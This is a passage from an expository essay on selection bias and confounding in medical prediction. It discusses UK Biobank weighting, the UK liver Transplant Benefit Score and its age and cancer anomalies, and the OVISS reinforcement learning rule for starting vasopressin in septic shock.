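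Researchers must know what influenced volunteering. If the census recorded smoking but not frailty, they could only give all smokers one weight and all non-smokers another, so the risk would still be 20% in both groups.

Van Alten and colleagues calculated weights for UK Biobank from characteristics that the census also records, including age, sex, education, employment, home ownership and self-reported health. Weighting raised the share of participants in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure. It also removed, on average, 87% of the bias in a set of relationships between pairs of these characteristics. This test favours the weights, because they were designed to match the same characteristics. When the team left both characteristics in a pair out of the weights, weighting removed about 69% of the bias.

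Weighting also changed results that cannot be checked against the census. It raised the estimated death rate among people who did no physical activity from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of the most active. The second figure is more credible only if the weights account for whatever made inactive people volunteer or stay away.

Weighting reduces precision because a few participants then represent many people. After weighting, UK Biobank is only as informative as a representative sample 32% of its size. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* built different weights from a national health survey, and these ranged from 0.02 to 50. No weights can account for people who died before the invitations went out, since the 2011 census does not include them either.

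### Limiting the possible error

Researchers often lack detailed population data on everything that affects selection. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate how large a model's average error could be in the population when they have such data for only some of the causes, such as age or income. For all other variables they need only the population's mean and variance. The bound is

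error in the population ≤ average over the study of (w × φ × error)

The weight w corrects for the well-documented causes, as in ordinary reweighting. The factor φ allows for the remaining causes by comparing how common a person's predictors and outcome are in the study with how common they would be under the worst value of those causes.

Suppose the researchers in the invented study have full data on smoking but know only how common frailty is in the population. The model predicts a 20% risk for everyone. The error, measured as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 0.64 for each death and 0.04 for each survivor. The average error is 0.16 among volunteers and 0.205 in the population. The bound counts deaths as if everyone were frail and survivors as if everyone were robust, which gives 0.307. This is valid but cautious, because nobody can be both frail and robust.

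The method assumes that the study includes every kind of person in the population and recorded all the causes of selection. An algorithm identifies the less well-documented causes by checking which variables it must adjust to match the population means. If the study had not recorded frailty, the bound could fail.

Liu and colleagues tested it with All of Us, an American research programme, by simulating biased selection from 255,612 participants. The bound was at least as high as the true error in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the estimate from the best of the simpler weighting methods. They also trained models on emergency patients from one Boston hospital and applied them to All of Us. For hypertension and diabetes, where they could check the result, the bound was close to the true error. But they treat All of Us as nationally representative, even though its participants are volunteers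 too, as *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* points out.

### Patients whose predictors were measured

Selection also occurs when researchers drop patients with missing test results. Delord's *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (2026) gives the example of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts kidney failure within two or five years in people with chronic kidney disease. Its usual version requires a urine test for the protein albumin, but national audits in the UK found that only about 30% of these patients have one each year. Doctors order it when a blood test shows declining kidney function, or when something else, such as diabetes, worries them. Having a urine result is therefore a collider. Tested patients with fairly good kidney function probably had another reason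 for concern, so an analysis restricted to tested patients can understate how much kidney function matters. Delord does not estimate how large this error is for the equation.

The paper on nested models does estimate one, for lactate in intensive care. Of 11,362 stays, 50.6% included a lactate test in the first 24 hours. In-hospital mortality was 18.4% with the test and 10.3% without it. Delord built a model from tested patients using age, consciousness, kidney function and other routine measurements, but not lactate, and applied it to the untested patients. It predicted 12.3% mortality, two percentage points too high (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17). The routine measurements therefore accounted for most of the difference between the groups. The rest probably reflects signs that prompted doctors to order the test but were not in the model. For example, tested patients were far more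 often on a ventilator.

Researchers commonly fill in missing results with estimates based on similar patients who had the test. Delord proves that when these estimates use only the model's other predictors, the average error stays the same. With estimated lactate values, the predictions for untested patients were again 2.0 points too high. In simulations, selection based on the model's own predictors caused almost no error. Selection based on other signs of illness caused errors of up to about five points for a simple yes-or-no outcome and nearly nine points for the risk of an event within five years. Adding the true value of the missing test, which is known only in a simulation, removed about half of that error when the test reflected the severity of illness.

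Delord recommends recalibrating predictions separately for tested and untested patients, which is possible when the outcomes of both groups are known. This corrects the average risk in each group but may leave errors for particular kinds of patients. Another option is to use only predictors that are available for everyone. FRACTURE-ML does this, and its 35-variable version was nearly as accurate as the 2,500-variable version.

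## The UK liver transplant score and survival without a transplant

Doctors deciding who should receive a donated liver would like to know how long each patient would live without one. Transplant registers seldom show this, because surgeons try to operate before the patient dies.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, has relied on estimates of survival without a transplant since 20 March 2018, when it introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre prioritised the patients it judged most in need. Now a computer ranks most adults on a single national list by their Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. The most urgent cases still come first. The score applies only to livers donated after brain death. When a liver is donated after the heart has stopped, the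 transplant centre still chooses the patient. The list held 781 people in March 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

### How the score ranks patients

The score is the number of extra days of life that a patient can expect over the next five years (1,826 days) from the liver on offer:

score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S₁(t) dt

S₂(t) is the chance of being alive t days after receiving this liver, and S₁(t) is the chance of being alive after t days without any transplant. Each integral, the area under a survival curve, equals the expected number of days alive within the five years. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000.

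Statisticians estimated the two curves from the UK Transplant Registry. Allen, Taylor and colleagues call the waiting-list model M1 and the post-transplant model M2 in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Together the models use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The team simulated three ways of ranking a separate set of patients: by M1 alone, which favours those likely to die soonest; by M2 alone, which favours those likely to live longest after a transplant; and by the difference between the two. They judged that ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths and years of life.

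The score uses classical statistics. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call it AI in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, in the loose sense that it comes from data and is too complex to work out in one's head. A reader objected in the comments that it is Cox regression, a standard method that did almost as well as a neural network at predicting Swedish hip fractures. The problems described below come from the records and the choice of what to predict, so a neural network would have had them too.

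### Patients who leave the list

A patient's data are censored when follow-up ends before the outcome is seen. In a study of survival without a transplant, patients on the waiting list are censored when they receive one. Ordinary survival methods assume that patients who leave the list would have fared like similar patients who stay. If the patients who leave are the ones who were getting worse, the censoring is informative, and the model underestimates the risk of waiting.

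In an invented example, 200 patients with identical test results join a transplant list. Six months later, 50 have died, 60 have become much worse and 90 are stable. Surgeons give transplants to 50 of the 60 who became worse. Without a transplant, 40% of the worse patients and 10% of the stable ones would die over the next six months.

| | Alive at six months | Transplanted | Still waiting | Deaths among those waiting | Deaths if nobody had a transplant |
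|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 60 | 50 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Stable | 90 | 0 | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 150 | 50 | 100 | 13 (13%) | 33 (22%) |

An ordinary analysis estimates one-year survival without a transplant at 65%, by multiplying survival in the first half of the year (75%) by survival in the second (87%). The true figure is 58.5%. Adding more test results from the day of registration to the model would not correct the estimate, because the patients all looked the same on that day.

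Inverse-probability weighting is meant to fix this, much as researchers reweighted the volunteers in UK Biobank. Of the 60 patients who became worse, ten stayed on the list, so each of the ten counts as six people. Their four deaths become 24, which brings the total to the correct figure of 33 deaths among 150 patients.

Weighting corrects the estimate only if the register records who became worse. If it does not, everyone still waiting gets the same weight of 1.5, and the estimated death rate stays at 13%. If surgeons had given all 60 a transplant, nobody would have been left to weight, and the overlap condition would have failed.

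The real waiting list comes close to that second problem. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper by NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians for the organisation's liver advisers, reported that the vast majority of patients had died, received a transplant or left the list for another reason within two years. Too few deaths occurred after that to estimate survival reliably, but the score needs a survival curve that extends to five years.

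### Why cancer seemed to lengthen life

The score uses separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) showed that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, so patients with cancer rarely ranked first.

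Narayanan and colleagues compare this with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. They suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. The reference patients that the statisticians used for the two models suggest they were healthier, but not younger. The one with cancer was 57 and had a bilirubin level of 22, while the one without was 51 and had a level of 62. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, so a typical patient with cancer had a tumour in a liver that still worked fairly well. The cancer model probably had little information about patients with both a tumour and a failing liver.

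The liver transplant score had no cancer term, because the effect of cancer lay in the difference between two models. Researchers had to enter the same patient's details into both models to find it, whereas a doctor looking at the pneumonia model could see that the asthma term was negative.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the letter argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. It also pointed out that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Recurrence is a good reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but it does not explain longer survival without one. A more stable liver also cannot explain a difference between two patients whose liver tests are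 the same.

The scheme's monitoring committee had also raised concerns about how few offers went to patients with cancer. These patients made up 21% of the group that the statisticians used for their 2021 simulations, but received only 12% of the transplants. They also made up 18 of the 61 patients who died or became too ill to stay on the list.

### The 2022 update

In these Cox models, the baseline is a reference patient's survival curve, S₀(t), from which the model calculates everyone else's:

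S₁(t) = S₀(t)^exp(βx)

Here x stands for the patient's characteristics and β for the model's weights for those characteristics. If the reference curve for cancer is too high, the model will overestimate survival for every patient with cancer, however good the weights are.

The statisticians tested 14 versions of the score by simulating the allocation of 559 livers among 1,194 patients. The table shows four of them. The reference curve also depended on the year the reference patient joined the list, and this seemingly minor choice made a large difference.

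| Version | Livers offered first to a patient with cancer | Deaths and removals | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest reference year | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest reference year | 21% | 45 | 3,740 |
| Version recommended | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

The working group rejected every version that ranked patients with cancer first for fewer than 10% of livers, because it considered this unfair to them. Those versions had the highest estimated patient-years, the scheme's own measure, so the group accepted a lower total to make access fairer. These estimates depend on uncertain survival curves.

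For the recommended version, the group replaced the reference curves estimated from the UK list with curves based on published figures. For patients without cancer, it used short-term death rates, applied day by day over five years. For patients with cancer, it used survival rates among people who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. The doctors found these curves more plausible. But short-term death rates may not hold for five years, and people who never received a transplant may differ from those who did, so selection could still distort the results.

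The new version came into use on 4 October 2022. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities was still asking whether the 2022 update had helped patients with cancer. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood.

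One alternative is to fit a single model to both groups of patients, as in *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*. The paper describes the opposite imbalance in the United States, where patients with liver cancer wait less and die less often on the list than other patients.

### What the five-year cap does

The update was also likely to send more livers to older people. Patients aged 60 or over made up 33% of the simulated list. They had received 38% of the actual transplants and would receive 45% under the recommended version. The working group attributed the increase to the higher priority for patients with cancer, who tend to be older.

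Several of the researchers who found the cancer anomaly published a study of age in 2024. They calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, combined with synthetic data. By three standard measures, liver disease was equally severe in patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over, but the median score was 706 in the younger group and 1,317 in the older one.

Nearly all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 861 days for the younger patients and 263 for the older ones. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,573 and 1,599 days. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when their disease was too mild to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score that high.

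The younger and older patients have similar predicted survival after a transplant because the model's predictions cover only the first five years. About 85% of transplant patients survive those five years, according to Narayanan and colleagues. Suppose this holds for both groups, that the survivors then live another 30 years if they are younger and 12 if they are older, and that nobody lives beyond five years without a transplant.

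| Expected years of life | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, with a transplant | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| First five years, without one | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Later years, with a transplant | 25.5 | 10.2 |
| Whole gain | 27.4 | 13.9 |

Over a lifetime, the younger patients would gain about twice as much as the older ones, but the score counts only half as much benefit for them. Raising the cap to ten years would not reverse the order, since most patients in both groups would still be alive. With these numbers, the cap would have to be about 19 years for the younger group to move ahead. Few patients have been followed for that long, and those patients had their transplants when surgery and drugs were different.

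The developers chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people.

Giving priority to the older patient can still be sensible. If she will probably die within months and the younger patient can wait two years, offering her the first liver and him the next may save both. But the score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, while the alternative for most patients is to wait for another liver. If new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, the younger patient may wait until he is dangerously ill. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than those over 60.

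The predicted gap in survival without a transplant may also be too large. The 2024 study warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. The study's figures are the score's own predictions, so they show how the score treats age but not whether the score is right.

Patients could not easily find out how age affected their score. Narayanan and colleagues recount a *Financial Times* investigation into the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident. Her doctors could not override it, and she could not appeal. She saw how much age mattered when she found an online calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, the Edinburgh professor who later commented on the radiotherapy paper.

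### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Narayanan and colleagues use the term "target-construct mismatch" for a difference between what a model predicts and what its users want to know. The liver score predicts days of life gained within five years, but the aim was to increase the years of life gained from each liver. Even if the model predicts those days accurately, it can still rank patients in the wrong order.

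The best-known example is an American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which hospitals treated as a measure of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score.

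Suppose a programme accepts patients with a predicted cost of at least $10,000 a year. In one group, each chronic disease leads to $2,500 of care, so a patient qualifies with four diseases. In another group, people find it harder to see a doctor and each disease leads to only $2,000 of care, so a patient needs five. The cost predictions are correct for both groups, so a calibration check would not reveal that patients in the second group must be sicker to qualify.

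Developers can choose a better target for such an algorithm, because health records also contain diagnoses and test results. These have gaps too, but they reflect illness more directly than a bill does. The liver score is harder to correct, because a longer horizon would bring its target closer to the aim but would require even more information about survival without a transplant.

### Comparing results before and after 2018

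Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival measured from the day of listing improved. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

Results over a longer period are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, compares adults who joined the list before and after the change. Of those who joined before it, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Of those who joined afterwards, 6% to 12% did, depending on the year. Within two years, the figures were 12% to 14% before the change and 9% to 14% after it. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

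These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the score, because the scheme also replaced regional offering of livers with a national list. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may explain some of the improvement, since it helps very ill patients in regions that used to receive too few livers. A national list that ranked patients by the old measure of severity might have produced as much improvement.

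Other things changed after the scheme began. The pandemic suspended offers to named patients from March to July 2020, and four centres closed temporarily the following winter. A software error affected offers for eight days in 2019, and the score itself changed in 2022 and 2023. The number of livers transplanted from brain-dead donors also fell, from 819 in the year before the scheme to an average of about 657 a year over the next seven and a half years. Fewer livers would tend to increase deaths on the waiting list, so the score may have done more good than appears from the later figures.

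Simulations avoid these changes by allocating the same livers to the same patients under different rules. But when a simulation gives a liver to a different patient, it must estimate how long the actual recipient would have lived without a transplant. This estimate comes from a waiting-list model, so errors in that model affect both the score and the simulation used to test it.

A randomised comparison would be more convincing but difficult to design. If a computer ranked patients by one rule for half of the livers and by another for the rest, both rules would affect every patient on the list. Random allocation is possible, though, because the scheme already randomly sends about 10% of the livers in the main offering stage to a separate list for patients with unusual reasons for a transplant, such as unbearable itching.

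### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme, and in March the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The charities asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, look beyond five years and take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient described more than three years of waiting as existing rather than living.

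PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the final report in September 2025, describes the main recommendations. The reviewers proposed a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond the usual blood tests. The score would no longer use age without adjustment. Patients with cancer or unusual conditions would be in the same system as everyone else, and certain diagnoses would earn standard extra points. The reviewers also recommended an appeals process, a calculator that shows patients their scores, and a design that is easier to update. PSC Support noted that some changes agreed under the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

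A score based on need would no longer depend on predicted survival after a transplant, so the cap would matter less. But need would still include the risk of dying without a transplant, and researchers would still have to estimate that risk for patients who usually leave the list within two years. The UK's older measure of severity, UKELD, also comes from the survival of patients on the transplant list. Quality of life is also hard to include, because doctors lack validated ways to measure it in these patients.

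In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who had reported the cancer anomaly, would lead its implementation. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant also listed evaluating and implementing any changes from the review as continuing work.

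## A vasopressin rule learned from intensive-care records

The models described so far estimate a risk or a benefit, and people then decide what to do. Reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, produces a rule for what to do. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used it to work out when doctors should start giving vasopressin. Their study, OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals.

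In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure falls so low that patients need drugs to raise it. Doctors start with norepinephrine. If that is not enough, international guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that also constricts blood vessels, but they do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Practice therefore varies widely, and an algorithm can learn from this variation.

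### How the algorithm learned

A reinforcement learning program usually learns by trial and error. A chess program, for example, plays many games and adjusts its moves according to who wins. Nobody can let a program experiment on patients in shock, so researchers train medical programs on records of what doctors did. The best-known early example is the AI Clinician of 2018, which recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers concluded, again from past records, that its choices were on average better than doctors', according to *OVISS*, a review of the vasopressin study on the intensive-care website The Bottom Line.

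Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each stay into hours, up to 120. For each hour, the algorithm had a state, an action and a reward. The state was the recorded data, such as blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The action was to start vasopressin or not. The reward was points for what happened next, which The Bottom Line lists.

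| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Death in hospital (applied to the final hour) | −20 |
| Organ failure score falls within six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls within six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mm Hg within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls within four hours | +1 |

The algorithm estimates a value Q for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

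Here r is the reward for the hour, s′ is the state an hour later, and "max" means the formula assumes that the better action is taken next. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so each further hour of delay makes a reward count 1% less. The algorithm begins with a rough guess for Q, then repeatedly applies the formula to every hour in the records. The resulting rule is to start vasopressin whenever starting has a higher Q than waiting.

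The rule depends heavily on how points are assigned. The Bottom Line notes that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns the same 24 points for survival as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a late death, so at the start of the stay, a death at hour 120 counts for only 6 points instead of 20.

Vasopressin could earn nearly as many points without improving survival. It raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. A high norepinephrine dose raises the standard organ failure score, but vasopressin doesn't count towards it, so replacing one drug with the other can lower the score. Together, the higher blood pressure, reduced norepinephrine and lower score are worth 5 points. When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave each component of the reward the same weight, their results were no longer statistically significant.

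### What the rule advised

The team derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five hospitals in California. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. The table compares the rule with what doctors did for those 10,217 patients. All rows but the first give medians when vasopressin was started.

| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
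| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The medians describe different groups of patients. The rule would have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 people whose doctors never gave it, and these people were probably less ill. The figures therefore do not show that the rule would treat the same patient one hour sooner.

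The rule recommended vasopressin at some point for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it. The recommended and actual hours matched in only 338 cases (14%).

### Estimating the value of a rule nobody used

To estimate how patients would have fared under the rule, the team first used weighted importance sampling. This method looks for patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule advised, and gives more weight to those for whom that decision was unusual:

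estimated reward = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Rᵢ is patient i's total reward. The weight wᵢ is the probability of the patient's recorded treatment decisions under the rule, divided by their probability under the doctors' usual practice. If the rule always gives a definite yes or no, the probability under the rule is 1 when the doctors' decisions matched the rule every hour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that doctors make a single decision for each of 2,000 patients, and that a rule advises vasopressin for everyone.

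| | Patients | Started by doctors | Weight if started | Average reward if started | Average reward if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Low lactate | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 76 |

The 600 patients who received the drug had an average reward of 46.7, lower than the average of 55.7 for all 2,000. The rule looks harmful in this comparison only because most of the 600 had high lactate. With the weights, both lactate groups count equally and the estimate for the rule is 60, which is 4.3 points above the average for all 2,000.

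The method discards the 1,400 patients whose doctors did not start the drug. The 100 treated patients with low lactate carry half of the total weight, so a few unusual cases among them could change the estimate. The estimate is only as precise as one from 333 equally weighted patients, by a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

When a rule involves many decisions, even fewer patients will have been treated as it advises. If doctors have a 5% chance of starting vasopressin in any hour, the chance that they start it in exactly the fourth hour is 0.95³ × 0.05, or 4.3%. Out of 1,000 patients for whom the rule advises starting in the fourth hour, only about 43 will have started then and count, each with a weight of about 23.

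In OVISS, the doctors' treatment can have matched the rule's advice throughout for at most 1,671 of the 10,217 patients (16%). That count includes the 338 patients who started vasopressin at the hour the rule advised and all 1,333 for whom the rule never advised it, although doctors may have given it to some of them. The estimated gain from the rule was 31 reward points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 test patients in California, it was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. These points cannot be converted into lives saved, because better laboratory results or a lower dose of norepinephrine also add points.

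The Bottom Line raises two further concerns. Doctors and the rule probably disagree most about difficult cases, so the estimate relies on the clearer ones. The weights also depend on a second model that estimates how likely doctors were to take each action, and the study did not report how accurate that model was. If the true chance of an action is 5% and the model estimates it at 2.5%, the patient counts twice as much as she should.

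Scarce data also affect the learning itself. The algorithm could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, and the team did not penalise it for doing so. It always takes the higher of two estimates, so it tends to favour whichever is too high by chance. Estimates based on few patients are the least reliable.

### Severity that only the doctor could see

The second method, a weighted regression, used more of the data. It compared hours in which doctors acted as the rule advised with hours in which they did not, adjusting for the patient's recorded condition. Following the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the 10,217 patients died. If the odds ratio reflected cause and effect and applied to all of them, following the rule would lower the death rate to about 36%.

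CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the result as an effect of the drug. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor interviewed in the article, thought OVISS showed that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, but not that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. The article's conclusion and hers about timing both assume no unmeasured confounding.

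There was probably some unmeasured confounding. The records left out the source of the infection and how quickly doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. The Bottom Line adds that the algorithm had no heart ultrasound scans and no measure of how fast blood returned to the skin after pressure, both of which doctors may use at the bedside.

Confounding by indication usually makes a drug look worse than it is, but it can also make a drug look better. Doctors may hesitate to give vasopressin, which constricts blood vessels, to a patient whose heart pumps weakly. In an invented example, 2,000 patients have identical records, the rule advises vasopressin for all of them, and the drug has no effect on survival. Half have a weak heart, which shows on a scan that is not in the records. Doctors start vasopressin in 40% of patients with a strong heart and 20% of those with a weak one.

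| | Started | Deaths | Not started | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heart | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| Weak heart | 200 | 100 (50%) | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| All | 600 | 220 (37%) | 1,400 | 580 (41%) |

The odds ratio in the bottom row is 0.82, almost the same as in OVISS, even though the drug has no effect. The algorithm would learn from these records that starting the drug is better than waiting, and the evaluation would appear to confirm it. External validation would not expose the error if doctors elsewhere were equally cautious.

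The Bottom Line suggests that reinforcement learning can avoid confounding better than an ordinary study of past records because it can combine measurements that change over time. This helps adjust for recorded measurements, but an algorithm cannot adjust for a scan that is missing from its data.

The kidney results are another reason for caution. Following the rule was associated with 53% lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). Randomised trials of vasopressin have found little improvement in kidney problems, according to The Bottom Line. Both results could be right, because OVISS studied when to give the drug rather than whether to give it, but such a large difference in odds may well come from confounding.

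### How strong a confounder would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value, which is the minimum strength an unmeasured confounder would need to explain a result completely. The calculation uses the risk ratio, and for a common outcome such as death in septic shock, this is roughly the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9. Because the ratio is below 1, the next step is to invert it, which gives 1.11. Then

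E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A confounder could therefore account for the whole result if it multiplied the risk of death by 1.46 and was 1.46 times as common among patients whose doctors did not follow the rule. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. In the invented example, a weak heart multiplied the risk of death by 1.67 and was 1.71 times as common among patients who did not get vasopressin.

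The paper describes the confounder needed to explain away the rule's apparent benefit as one that increases both mortality and the likelihood of following the rule. Such a factor would make the rule look worse than it is. To create a false benefit, a factor must raise mortality and make doctors less likely to follow the rule, or lower mortality and make them more likely to follow it.

An E-value of 1.46 is modest for patients this ill, because one unrecorded sign of a failing organ could easily raise the risk of death by half. The same formula gives 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, so a confounder of that strength could make the result statistically insignificant.

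The team also ran two tests with comparisons that should show no effect. In the first, following the rule was not associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. But a weak heart would not affect the hour of death in this way either, so the test can't detect that kind of confounding. In the second, more useful test, they found no benefit from routinely starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. If early vasopressin were merely a sign of attentive staff, patients who started at two hours should also have done better.

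Other checks weakened the main result. When the team adjusted for hospital and unit characteristics in the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). It was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) with a discount factor of 0.95, and the results were not significant with two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks.

### Evidence from trials

Two large randomised trials had already tested vasopressin. According to NEJM Clinician, VASST assigned 778 patients with septic shock to low-dose vasopressin or more norepinephrine, without patients or doctors knowing who received which. VANISH compared early vasopressin with norepinephrine. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, points out that neither trial found a survival benefit, and nor did a later meta-analysis. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention that vasopressin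 may have helped VASST patients with less severe shock, but chance could explain the difference between the subgroups (p = 0.10).

These trials do not directly contradict OVISS, because they compared vasopressin with norepinephrine rather than an earlier start with a later one. Studies of timing are more relevant, but their results vary by study design. *Early Vasopressin Administration in Septic Shock*, a summary of a review, reports that observational studies linked an early start to lower mortality. *Early vasopressin plus norepinephrine* (2025), a meta-analysis of six studies (two of them randomised trials) with 1,167 patients, found that an early start shortened the hospital stay but did not reduce mortality.

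A 2026 preprint emulated a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. Its supplement, *Online Resource 1. STROBE and TARGET Checklist*, describes 5,157 patients whose norepinephrine dose had reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. The researchers estimated that starting vasopressin within three hours, rather than at three to six, lowered 28-day mortality by 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 6.9).

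This adds less support for OVISS than it seems to. The patients came from two databases that also supplied 3,966 of the OVISS patients, and the records again lacked the heart scans and other bedside findings. Only 943 patients started vasopressin within three hours, and 323 started between three and six. A simple comparison of groups that small would have a confidence interval about 12 percentage points wide, and weighting normally makes it wider. The reported interval is 2.5 points wide, so the estimate is probably much less certain than reported.

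Following almost any sensible protocol may be associated with better survival. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) describes a hospital where the protocol was to withhold vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among 155 patients, 31% died when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they did not. The OVISS rule, however, often called for vasopressin below that dose. Doctors may depart from a protocol when a patient is unusual or doing badly, which would make both rules look beneficial.

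In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported that earlier vasopressin had shown no benefit over a later start in a study of 3,959 patients at 13 American hospitals. The study came from Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City, according to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026). It appears to be VASSPR, a cluster randomised trial that Intermountain sponsored, although ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives an enrolment of 2,050. VASSPR compared a lower and a higher threshold for adding vasopressin, and each cluster later switched to the other threshold.

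If 40% of patients died, as in OVISS, a trial of 3,959 people could measure a difference in mortality to within about three percentage points, though clustering would make the estimate somewhat less precise. The trial would probably have detected a five-point benefit. But VASSPR tested a recommendation, and doctors may not always have followed it. If it changed only half of the relevant decisions, a five-point benefit would shrink to 2.5 points, which the trial could miss.

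Defenders of OVISS could also fairly argue that its rule chooses the right moment for each patient, which a fixed threshold does not. Three simple thresholds did worse than the rule in the OVISS data. But the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, so much of any benefit would have to come from using the drug earlier and more often, and the trial result makes that less likely.

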